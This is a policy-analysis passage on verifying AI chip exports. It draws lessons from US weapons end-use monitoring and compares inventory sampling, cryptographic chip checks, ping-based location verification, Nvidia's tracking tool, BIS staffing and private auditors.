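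The DoD Office of Inspector General's January 2024 report summarizes earlier audits that found failures in easier conditions. In 2017, evaluators reported that US program managers in two of four European countries had not correctly carried out their duties for items subject to enhanced end-use monitoring, including Javelins and night vision devices.

An August 2020 evaluation found that US staff in Ukraine had generally followed the rules for Javelin missiles and launch units, and that the storage sites for these weapons met the security requirements. Ukraine was already fighting in the east, but this was before the full-scale invasion, and US staff could still make inspections.

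Monitoring of night vision devices went much worse. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2014, but its staff didn't start the required counts until 2018. In January 2020, the database still had errors in the devices' number, location and condition. Ukrainian forces had not always reported losses on time.

Some serial numbers were on stickers that became illegible or fell off, especially in combat, so inspectors couldn't match those devices to their records. The inspector general recommended permanent markings, but the work was unfinished in October 2024.

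Both kinds of equipment were in the same country and required annual counts, so the difference probably arose because soldiers regularly used night vision devices in the field.

### What the department has fixed

The auditors track what agencies do about each recommendation and close it once they are satisfied with the response. The dates below are those of the latest status reports.

| Audit | Recommendations | Closed | Open | Latest status |
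|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Office of Inspector General, January 2024 | 8 | 3 | 5 | October 2024 |
| GAO, March 2024 | 8 | 3 | 5 | July 2025 |
| GAO, August 2024 | 6 | 2 | 4 | May 2026 |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | December 2024 |

Officials have agreed to act on many of the open recommendations but haven't yet shown that they finished the work. By contrast, the Defense Department rejected GAO's advice to clarify which alleged violations belong on DSCA's central list, but issued guidance on this in July 2025 anyway.

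Officials have also made some progress on donated weapons. In August 2025, the Defense and State Departments set up a formal process to verify deliveries to Ukraine. State had updated the wording of its authorization letters by July 2025, but in May 2026 GAO was still monitoring whether State consistently shared authorizations with the US offices involved.

The broader fix is to replace emails and spreadsheets with an automated system that sends serial numbers directly to the monitoring database. In its reply to the January 2024 audit, DSCA estimated that the system would be in place by September 2025. In April 2025, officials told GAO that they planned to automate delivery tracking by September 2026, a one-year delay if this is the same project.

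## Counting accelerators in a foreign data center

At a missile depot, US staff can walk along the shelves and check each serial number against a list. Accelerators sit inside closed servers that may be running around the clock for paying customers, so checking every chip by eye would mean shutting the data center down. However, inspectors can use software to verify the identity of a working accelerator, which they can't do with a Stinger missile.

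No government appears to have published an inventory procedure for AI chips, but the hardware and existing research suggest what one would involve.

### Serial numbers for chips, boards and servers

A server has a serial number on its case. Each accelerator inside sits on a circuit board with its own serial number, which Nvidia prints on its data center boards and makes readable by software. The chip also has a permanent electronic identity tied to a secret key in the silicon.

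An inventory should probably track the boards and chips, and use the server's number only to locate them, because someone can take eight accelerators out of a server and leave the case in the rack with its label intact.

Sales records don't always include that level of detail. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts.

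It is also hard to keep the list current as chips change hands. CNAS proposed that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a central registry of each chip's identifier, buyer and location. The Chip Security Act would allow such a record but not require it. If nobody reports resales, inspectors could arrive with a list of chips that are no longer there. US staff had a similar problem with a list that included some donated Stingers, which had apparently never left the donor country.

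### What an inspector can see while the servers run

A visitor can count the servers, read the labels on their cases and compare the racks with the operator's floor plan without interrupting operations. The visitor can also check power readings, because a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can draw around 10 kilowatts at full load, while an empty case draws almost nothing.

Power readings are less useful for an exact count because power use varies with the workload. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include power meters among the devices that could check whether a data center has declared its computing accurately, but they say the method still has unsolved technical problems.

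To look at the boards, a technician has to shut the server down, pull it out of the rack and open it. If the server is one of hundreds training the same model, shutting it down can halt the whole job until the operator restarts it from the last saved point, so operators would object to opening more than a few servers.

Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, suggests a compromise in which the auditor checks that the number of servers matches expectations and then picks a few at random for closer inspection. Inspectors could also use seals, as Golden Sentry does on containers. After opening a server, an inspector could seal the lid and skip that server on the next visit if the seal was intact, though every repair would break a seal.

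### Failed and replaced chips

Accelerators break, so a large inventory never stays the same for long. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center fail each year. Technicians would then remove about 2,000 chips a year, or nearly 40 a week. They would typically send the failed board, or the whole server, back to the manufacturer for repair or replacement. A replacement board has a different serial number, so someone has to replace the old number on the inventory list.

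A dishonest operator could report working chips as failed and sell them, much as a corrupt officer could report a missile as fired and sell it. The chip fraud should be easier to catch because a failed chip, unlike a fired missile, still exists. Inspectors can ask the manufacturer whether it received the chip. If the operator says it scrapped the chip locally, inspectors can ask to see the remains or, as under Golden Sentry, insist on watching the disposal.

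Slow paperwork can make it look as if chips have been stolen. If the records in this example run a month behind, the list will include about 170 chips that technicians have already removed. That is less than 0.2 percent of the total, but it matters when inspectors are looking for small losses.

### Confirming a chip's identity by software

The operator's own software can list every accelerator's serial number in seconds without stopping work, but an operator who controls the software can make it report false numbers. A more reliable check uses the secret key in each chip.

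The inspector's computer sends a random number to the server, whose main processor passes it to the accelerator. The accelerator signs the number with its key. The inspector then checks the signature against the certificate the manufacturer issued for that chip and looks up the chip on the list. The random number changes each time, so the operator can't reuse an old answer.

This depends on the key staying inside the accelerator. A later technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that the server's main processor should only relay messages. If that processor could copy the key, the operator could produce valid signatures on a machine with no accelerator. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, where it is small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialized tools,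 but a smuggler with government backing might have them.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognizing a chip by physical quirks in its hardware, which would be useful if someone had stolen the chip's key. Their prototype matched chips to earlier readings with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. An inspector could rely on the method only if it also worked on hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips after months of wear.

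A valid signature also doesn't prove that the chip is in the room, because the server could forward the question over the network to an accelerator elsewhere. The inspector could rule this out for a few sampled servers by asking the operator to disconnect them from the network first, but that would interrupt their work.

Baker and colleagues expect determined states to find ways around security features in chips until researchers make substantial progress. Smugglers who resell servers for profit probably have fewer resources than those states, so a check too weak to support an arms control treaty might still catch them.

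### How many chips to check

An inspector can find out whether many chips are missing without checking all of them. If a share *d* of the chips on the list is missing, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If a fraction *d* of the chips is missing, each check has a probability of 1 − *d* of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *d*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

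For a data center with 100,000 chips, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Share missing | Chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 |

The total number of chips barely affects the chance of detecting a loss, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Three hundred checks would also give a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss among a million chips.

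If 300 checks find nothing missing, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the chips are missing. But 1 percent of 100,000 is 1,000 chips, worth about $34 million at the price implied by Megaspeed's purchases. If only one chip is missing, 300 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. Sampling would therefore be a poor way to protect Stingers, but it suits chips because they matter mainly in large numbers.

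The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the chips at random. If the operator chooses them, or can guess which racks the inspector will visit, the result is weak evidence about the rest of the building.

Sampling also assumes a reliable list. Suppose 100 chips have been stolen and another 170 appear to be missing because their repair records are late. A sample of 3,000 would include about three stolen chips and five with late records, and the inspector would have to trace all eight to find out which were stolen. If the records were as poor as those for weapons in Ukraine, most of the discrepancies in a sample would be clerical errors.

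Finally, the formula assumes that nobody moves chips during the check or between visits. An operator with two buildings could show the same servers in both unless the inspector recorded serial numbers and visited the buildings close together in time.

In practice, inspectors would sample servers rather than single chips. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If thieves took 125 whole servers, or 1 percent of the total, an inspector would need to check about 300 servers on the inventory to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. If they instead took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, 8 percent of the servers would be incomplete, and the inspector would need to open only about 36 for the same chance of finding one. A random sample is therefore less likely to detect the theft of whole servers, although a simple count of the racks might reveal it.

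Many known diversions are small. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of roughly $268,000 each, which is about the price of the chips in one eight-chip server. A sample of 300 would probably miss the loss of one server from a large data center.

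### How often to visit

Inspectors can use sampling to decide how many chips to check on one visit, but they also need to decide how often to visit. In a proposal for accredited private auditors, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The estimate assumes that inspectors visit sites with more chips more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

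A simplified calculation shows where a figure like 70 inspections a month could come from. Suppose inspectors visit a site at random times and make an average of *m* visits in six months. The chance of at least one visit is 1 − *e*^(−*m*), which reaches 95 percent when *m* is about 3. At 70 inspections a month, inspectors make 420 in six months, enough to average three at each of 140 sites. If those sites held a million chips in total, the average site would have about 7,100.

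This calculation covers only whether an inspector visits the right building in time. Detection also requires the inspector to notice the loss after arriving, which the sampling formula covers. If each visit had only a 50 percent chance of revealing a theft, three visits would be as good as 1.5 perfect ones, and the chance of detection would fall from 95 to about 78 percent. Inspectors would have to visit twice as often to make up the difference.

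A random chip may be more likely to be in a large site, which inspectors visit often, but smugglers can choose small sites. If the number of visits were strictly proportional to the number of chips, a site with 500 chips would get an average of 0.21 visits in six months, and the chance of at least one visit in that time would be about 19 percent. Inspectors could set a minimum number of visits for every site, at extra cost.

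The proposed budget works out to about $3,000 per inspection, at 70 inspections a month or 840 a year. That seems low if an inspector flies in and spends several days on site, but more plausible for a local auditor who covers several data centers in one trip. Grunewald treats the cost as an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. Even at ten times the price, the inspections would cost 0.05 percent as much as the chips.

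Avellar is less enthusiastic about routine visits in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, another IAPS paper. It calls on-site inspections effective but labor-intensive and costly, and recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. The difference may partly come from what each paper compares the cost to, since a sum that is trivial next to the price of the chips can still strain a small agency's budget.

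Random timing matters as well as frequency. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an operator with enough warning can remove incriminating items before auditors arrive. Rehman contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which include both random and scheduled visits. Advance notice would matter less if inspectors checked each chip's signature against a list instead of just counting boxes, much as Golden Sentry's teams check serial numbers.

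### Timing a chip's replies

Ping-based location verification could check chips between visits. It relies on the fact that a signal can't travel faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond.

Suppose an operator says a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and gets a signed reply 3 milliseconds later. The signal had to go out and back, so the one-way trip took at most about half that time:

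1.5 milliseconds × 200 kilometers per millisecond = 300 kilometers

The chip can be no more than about 300 kilometers away by fiber. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The fast reply shows that the chip isn't in Hong Kong, as long as nobody has copied its key.

A slow reply reveals less about where the chip is. At 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, which includes both Johor and Hong Kong. Even a nearby chip can reply slowly, because cables rarely run straight, networks get busy and the chip takes time to sign its answer. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

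The technical outline deals with this by having each landmark measure the delay many times, typically 20, and keep the shortest result. Combining estimates from several landmarks then narrows the area. Timing signals between landmarks, whose positions are known, also shows how delay relates to distance on real networks. Regulators would investigate only if suspicious readings continued over hours or days.

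Earlier studies cited in the outline used such methods to locate devices to within about 100 kilometers, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, but not the building. A ping couldn't distinguish an approved data center in Johor from a warehouse across town, or show whether the operator kept the doors locked. Golden Sentry's annual counts cover both the item and its storage.

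GPS would be more precise, but IAPS notes that GPS signals may not reach a data center's interior and that attackers can fake them with equipment costing about $200. A short delay is harder to fake. Tech Policy Press objects that users can easily route pings through proxy networks or disable them. The proxy objection is weak, because the detour normally slows the reply and so enlarges the area where the chip could be. The objection about disabling pings is stronger, because regulators would then know that something was wrong but not where the chip was.

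IAPS describes a subtler attack, in which a smuggler uses a private fiber line that carries signals faster than the public internet. A landmark that estimates distance from typical internet delays could then place a chip closer than it is. The line couldn't exceed the speed of light in fiber, so it wouldn't make a chip in Hong Kong appear to be in Johor. The attack could matter near a border, which is why the outline calls for more landmarks there.

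The method also works only on chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers have good opportunities at that stage.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's September 2026 study put this method up against the alternatives. The researchers used four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They judged only ping-based verification and physical inspections good enough on all four. They rejected GPS, methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, inventory management tools, video inspections and inspections by mail. All of these fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy, as Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

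Avellar notes that an operator could stage a video walkthrough or use AI to fake the feed. Avellar would still use video as a cheap middle step when pings look suspicious, before sending anyone. That seems reasonable if investigators respond to a convincing video by lowering the case's priority rather than closing it.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Pings detected at least as many per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Inspection costs grow with the number of sites and visits, while a landmark can handle more chips at little extra cost.

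This is strong evidence that pings are cheaper under the conditions CSET considered. But the ten million scenarios all depend on the same researchers' assumptions about costs, smugglers and detection rates, so they aren't independent tests. Nobody has yet run a mandatory ping system against smugglers trying to beat it.

CSET calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than IAPS's early estimate of under $1 million. Both could be right, because IAPS described a basic system to detect smuggling into restricted countries, and a worldwide system with reliable reporting would cost more.

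CSET also says the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It expects pings to make smuggling more expensive but not to stop it, and recommends a central ping system with physical inspections to follow up leads.

The researchers propose that BIS at first let each company choose a method. After a testing period, BIS could require the one that worked best. A single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET also proposes that an independent, BIS-certified company run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

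This plan would miss a smuggler who learned to fool the pings, unless inspectors also made some random visits. Blue Lantern's targeted checks similarly miss smugglers who never raise suspicion.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has started to put part of this into practice. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

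A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool combines these data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where the chips are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the results are meant for BIS audits.

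This gives BIS something close to a continuous inventory, but only of a limited set of chips. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than six times that number, measured in H100-equivalents. The requirement also doesn't cover buyers that pose as something other than a neocloud, or chips that a reseller diverts before anyone installs the software.

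Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it profits from the sales it is checking. The independent operator that CSET proposes would reduce that problem. In the meantime, Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers after shipment.

### Megaspeed and the Supermicro indictment

Nvidia's search for Megaspeed's chips shows why a good list of where chips are matters more than a clever way of sampling them. Nvidia's auditors reportedly couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips at first, because it was difficult to work out which buildings to search. If those chips had instead been missing from known locations, 37 percent of the list would have been wrong, and seven random checks would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

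If, as Nvidia says, it later found nearly all of the missing chips in other warehouses, the first shortfall was partly a failure to locate lawful stock, like the late counts in Ukraine. Pings would have been little help because the chips in storage weren't running.

An official visit doesn't necessarily settle such a case either. BIS agents made an on-site check with local law enforcement in Singapore in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Later that year, the US government was still asking Nvidia to find out where Megaspeed's chips were.

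Inspectors also need to determine whether the servers they are shown are genuine. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes how smugglers can pass a compliance inspection by showing nonworking replicas while the real servers go elsewhere. Prosecutors allege this kind of deception in the March 2026 US indictment over Supermicro servers worth about $2.5 billion.

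Counting boxes or reading serial numbers wouldn't expose a replica server with the right case and a copied label. Requesting a cryptographic signature would, because a replica has no chip with a valid key. The inspector has to choose which servers to test and can't let the operator run the test and report the result. In a warehouse, the inspector would also need someone to unpack the chosen servers and switch them on.

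## Who carries out the checks

Even a good test requires someone to go to the data center, choose the servers and run it. In the weapons programs, Americans who already work at the embassy make most of the equivalent visits. BIS has far fewer people abroad, and one proposal would have private companies do most chip inspections instead.

### Embassy staff with other jobs

DDTC directs Blue Lantern from Washington, but embassy staff make the inquiries. In fiscal 2025 State began a little over 390 checks in 82 countries, fewer than five per country, so an average embassy gets a new case every two or three months. This is a small burden, but few officers will do enough checks to get good at spotting a front company. The questions DDTC can include in its cable to the embassy are therefore important.

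Golden Sentry relies on military staff in the Defense Department's security cooperation organizations. These are offices abroad, usually in an embassy, that manage arms transfers and, according to GAO, work with the host country's forces on security matters generally.

This arrangement is cheap, and it gives the job to people who already know the local officers and bases. But they must also get weapons delivered and keep relations friendly, which leaves them less time for inventories. That may help explain why most embassy offices in the inspector general's follow-up favored self-reporting even in peacetime.

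Chip inspectors would lack the routine access to sites that weapons inspectors can have. An American officer may visit a Moroccan air base several times a year on other business, but no US official has a regular reason to be inside a commercial data center in Johor, so each chip inspection would require a separate trip.

### Too few people for Ukraine

Checks can lapse when the workload rises and the staff shrinks, as happened in Ukraine in 2022. On February 12, the United States ordered most of its officials to leave the country, including those responsible for monitoring. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the embassy's defense cooperation staff couldn't do inventories until July, when they moved to logistics hubs in neighboring countries. By October they had resumed limited inventories inside Ukraine.

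The US embassy in Kyiv had reopened in August with fewer staff, and security rules barred US officials from most areas outside the city. Embassy staff asked Ukrainian officers by video call, email and text message about weapons they couldn't inspect in person.

From fiscal 2016 through 2021, the Defense Department had authority to provide less than $2 billion in aid under its two main programs for Ukraine. GAO found that by the end of September 2023, the United States had planned more than $42 billion under the same two programs. Officials said their existing procedures couldn't handle that volume of equipment.

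Some of the staffing problem was outside the war zone. In June 2023 the inspector general reported that the hubs in Poland did not always have enough US personnel present to record serial numbers before Ukrainian officials took the weapons. The weapons were easiest to count at these hubs, and a few more people there could have prevented some of the later gaps without putting anyone in danger.

US European Command later wrote standard procedures for the hubs and trained the people working there. The military departments also reported more serial numbers before shipment. BIS could similarly have someone record chips' serial numbers at the server factory, where a small team could process thousands before the chips went to different places.

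### BIS officers abroad

Unlike embassy staff, export control officers work mainly on export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists only 12 officers, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. The officers also work with foreign governments on enforcement. Where no officer covers a region, the bureau sends special agents from the United States to do the checks.

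Grunewald points out that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the same complaint and calls the region central to AI chip smuggling.

The license requirements that BIS introduced in November 2026 increase the demands on Southeast Asia, where four of the five covered countries are located. The fifth, Brazil, is in South America, where BIS had no officer in 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not establish how much diversion the new licenses would prevent compared with better enforcement of the old rules.

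The overseas staff has probably grown since 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that he wanted to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes the 25 as export control officers. If so, BIS doubled the program in about a year, but the figure could also include vacant posts or other kinds of staff. Kessler did not say where the 25 worked (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), but Southeast Asia may have more than one officer by now.

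### The agents who follow up

When a visit turns up something suspicious, criminal investigators at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follow up. BIS had about 150 of them in 2025. A BIS document put their average workload at 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents who handle similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, though elsewhere the same document gives 26 cases plus 19 leads. If BIS hired only inspectors, it could end up with more suspects than its investigators can pursue.

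The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument soon after the first chip controls in October 2022. In its paper *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, current and former BIS staff described databases that crashed routinely and analysts who relied mainly on Google searches and Excel. CSIS estimated that better software could make an analyst five to ten times as productive. But analysts were already finding more companies to inspect than BIS staff could handle, so CSIS recommended 48 more enforcement positions as well as new technology.

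Former officials told CSIS that Russian and Chinese military buyers could sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering its illegal activity could take the US government years. More analysts and agents might speed up the investigations, but they can do little to slow the creation of shell companies.

Agents and officers also aren't necessarily qualified to inspect a data center. In 2025, BIS had 33 technical staff who determined whether goods needed a license. Its new engineers would mainly do the same work and testify in court. Inspectors would still need training to test a server's cryptographic signature and recognize a replica.

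### Budgets and vacancies

BIS has received more money over the past decade, but much of it went to other work. GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025) found that funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. More than half of the 182 new positions went to an office that deals with foreign threats to American technology supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant.

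Enforcement positions grew by 44 percent over that period, from 171 to 247. BIS's end-use checks grew by 46 percent between 2013 and 2023, roughly in proportion to its staff. That trend gives little reason to expect many more inspections without many more people.

Funding has also been unpredictable. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, or 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senators from both parties challenged the decision. Congress then gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of $44 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*.

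The enforcement unit received much of that increase. Its funding rose from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $301 million for fiscal 2027. Mayer Brown reports that the fiscal 2026 money includes at least $10 million for enforcing limits on who may use AI chips and related technology and for what purposes. The provision doesn't reserve that money for inspections, so BIS could spend it on investigations.

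BIS as a whole requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The new staff would include 290 enforcement agents. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would also give BIS more money, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, but a committee bill is only one stage in the budget process.

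GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, which makes it hard to judge whether the requested number of people is right. BIS last attempted a plan for the whole bureau in 2016. Officials couldn't say whether anyone had used it after fiscal 2017, because the employees associated with it had left. BIS said it had used a staffing model for a newer assessment in 2024, but it didn't give GAO the model. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

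Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request would increase it from 299 positions to 669, but even one order of magnitude would mean about 3,000.

David Peters, who runs the unit, argues that it pays for itself. He told a House subcommittee that it generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, more than three times its funding (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). This is a reasonable argument for hiring investigators, but it doesn't show that site visits pay for themselves. A few big settlements can dominate the total, and a visit that deters a smuggler brings in no fine.

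### The workload for a million chips

At Grunewald's rate, a million chips would need 840 inspections a year. The table applies that rate to fleets of different sizes and compares the results with the total number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025.

| Chips to monitor | Inspections a year | Share of BIS's 1,840 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 136,000 (Megaspeed's reported imports) | about 114 | 6% |
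| 1 million | 840 | 46% |
| 5 million | 4,200 | 228% |

Checking about 2.2 million chips would take as many inspections as BIS now carries out in total, leaving none for machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else it controls. These figures are only a rough guide, because the number of inspections would depend on how many buildings held the chips. A million chips in ten huge data centers would need fewer trips than a million spread over a thousand small ones.

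The comparison also counts all checks equally, although visiting a small distributor might take an afternoon and opening servers to test their chips could take days. If each chip inspection took two people three days, including travel and paperwork, 840 inspections would take 5,040 working days, or about 23 people working 220 days a year. That is nearly all of the 25 officials BIS says it has overseas. If Congress funded all 65, and they did nothing but inspect data centers, they could cover about 2.8 million chips.

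Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than funding. At Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million a year per million chips, the $10 million for AI chip enforcement would pay for inspections of four million chips. If inspections cost ten times as much, the money would still cover 400,000, about three times Megaspeed's reported imports. But BIS needs time to recruit and train inspectors and find them posts abroad, in places such as Singapore.

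CSET's plan, in which inspectors mainly follow up suspicious pings, would probably need fewer visits than these figures assume.

### Private export auditors

Grunewald proposes moving most inspections out of government. A company importing certain controlled goods would have to hire an export auditor, much as a listed company hires an accounting firm to examine its books. The auditor would make random site visits and report evidence of violations to BIS.

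Each importer would hire a BIS-accredited auditor of its choice. Candidates include the Big Four accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, which already certify products and factories. New specialist firms could also apply. Because importers would pay for the audits, the number of inspectors could grow with chip sales without a new appropriation from Congress.

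BIS could make an audit a condition of an export license, or it could exempt exports from licensing if the importer used an approved auditor. The exemption would give companies a reason to volunteer for audits, because they could avoid waiting for a license, but the government would no longer review the export before the sale.

BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize a firm that failed to carry it out. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could start the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could then run it. At the inspection rate above, BIS would need more people than that to inspect even a million chips itself.

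The penalty is for failing to carry out the plan, so it is unclear who is liable if an auditor follows a weak plan and misses a diversion. Holding auditors responsible for every missing chip might drive good firms away, since Grunewald's estimate works out to only about $3,000 per inspection. A more lenient rule would let auditors collect the fee and check only what the plan required. The threat of losing accreditation might work better than fines, especially for a large firm with a reputation to protect.

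The obvious objection is that the auditor depends on the company it inspects. A firm that reports missing chips may lose the client, and importers may prefer auditors known for quick, undemanding visits. Importers gain little from the more effective methods that Grunewald expects competition to produce alongside cheaper ones, because honest importers want a low bill and dishonest ones want an auditor who finds nothing.

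The proposal's main protection against auditors favoring the importers who hire them is BIS oversight, through accreditation, approved plans and penalties. These set a minimum standard, but they don't remove the incentive to please the client. BIS could go further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund that importers finance. Importers then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with repeat business.

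BIS could also repeat some of the inspections. If it redid 5 percent of the 840 annual inspections for a million chips, it would make 42 visits a year. Suppose one firm did all 840 and falsified one report in ten. If a repeat visit always exposed a false report, 42 random repeats would have about a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. The repeats would have to follow soon after the originals, or the firm could say the chips had moved since.

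Grunewald's proposal would also allow manufacturers to be auditors. Nvidia has the technical knowledge, but it would have a worse conflict of interest than an accounting firm, because a failed audit could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in future chip sales, while the firm could lose only a modest fee.

Grunewald argues that BIS has relevant experience from the Validated End-User program, which also involves vetting companies, reading their reports and coordinating site visits. But BIS made no on-site reviews of exports under the program for three years. If BIS neglected the auditors in the same way, importers would be paying for inspections that nobody in government had checked.

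## What happens when a host government delays or refuses

Trained inspectors with an accurate list still need the host government's permission to go in. Private auditors might avoid some of the diplomacy, but a government that objected to them could keep them out too.

### What the host has to provide

The standard terms of a Foreign Military Sale provide only for scheduled inspections, so US staff propose a date and need the host to accept it. A government can therefore block a visit without refusing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes governments that don't answer requests, take steps that prevent a visit or won't schedule it in good time.

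Inspectors then need to get into the right building, usually with an escort who has the keys and the authority to open it. A host can let them onto a base but keep them out of the storeroom and bring the goods outside instead. Inspectors can count the goods this way but can't judge how well the host guards them.

They also need records of any item that isn't on site. If a missile has left with a military unit, a log book may be the only evidence of where it went. They also need someone to answer questions about who will use the goods and how. These answers matter most in Blue Lantern, because an embassy can finish a check without a visit.

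Companies can also refuse to cooperate, and refusal was the most common cause of unfavorable Blue Lantern findings in fiscal 2025. But a government can block checks on every buyer in the country, including those that would cooperate.

### Egypt's missiles and night vision devices

GAO's *Security Assistance* (2016) examines Egypt, which cooperated with end-use monitoring of some weapons but not others. The report covers fiscal 2011 through 2015, when the United States allocated Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in security aid. Almost all of the money went to buying and maintaining American weapons.

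Egypt had three types of equipment under enhanced monitoring: Stinger missiles, Harpoon missiles and certain night vision devices. US staff met at least 98 percent of the inventory requirements each year from 2011 through 2014, and by June 2015 they had accounted for every item.

GAO's auditors had good access to Egypt's Stinger missiles. In June 2015 they went to see a random sample of about 10 percent of them. They read the serial numbers on 95 percent of the sample, and Egyptian officials produced documents showing that their forces had deployed the rest or fired them in tests. The auditors also inspected the storage site, where opening a bunker took three keys. The alarms and cameras didn't work yet, which US staff already knew and blamed on a lack of funds.

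The night vision devices were harder to check. In February 2012, Egyptian officials kept a visiting Defense Department team out of a building where they stored many of the devices. In October 2014, they turned US embassy staff away from the same building. Both times they brought the devices to a central location, so the Americans could count them but not do the security inspection.

Egypt had agreed in writing to allow these inspections. Five of the six sales agreements for the devices contained the inspection clause, and a separate exchange of letters covered the sixth batch. In June 2012, four months after the first refusal, Egypt's defense ministry also signed a control plan that opened the storage sites to US inspectors, but Egypt later refused a second time.

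Egyptian officers said they had gathered the devices for the Americans' convenience and safety, because units were using them around the country, sometimes in dangerous places. That is plausible, and US staff suggested that Egypt confirm it by showing them either the storage site or the log books recording which devices were in the field. Egypt did neither, and the US official responsible couldn't explain why.

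The dispute ended without Egypt conceding. In December 2014, DSCA moved 96 percent of the devices that Egypt had received through Foreign Military Sales to routine monitoring, which doesn't require inspections of storage sites. DSCA relied on criteria it had issued in April 2013, so the change probably wasn't a response to the refusals. US staff inspected the two sites that held the remaining devices in early 2015.

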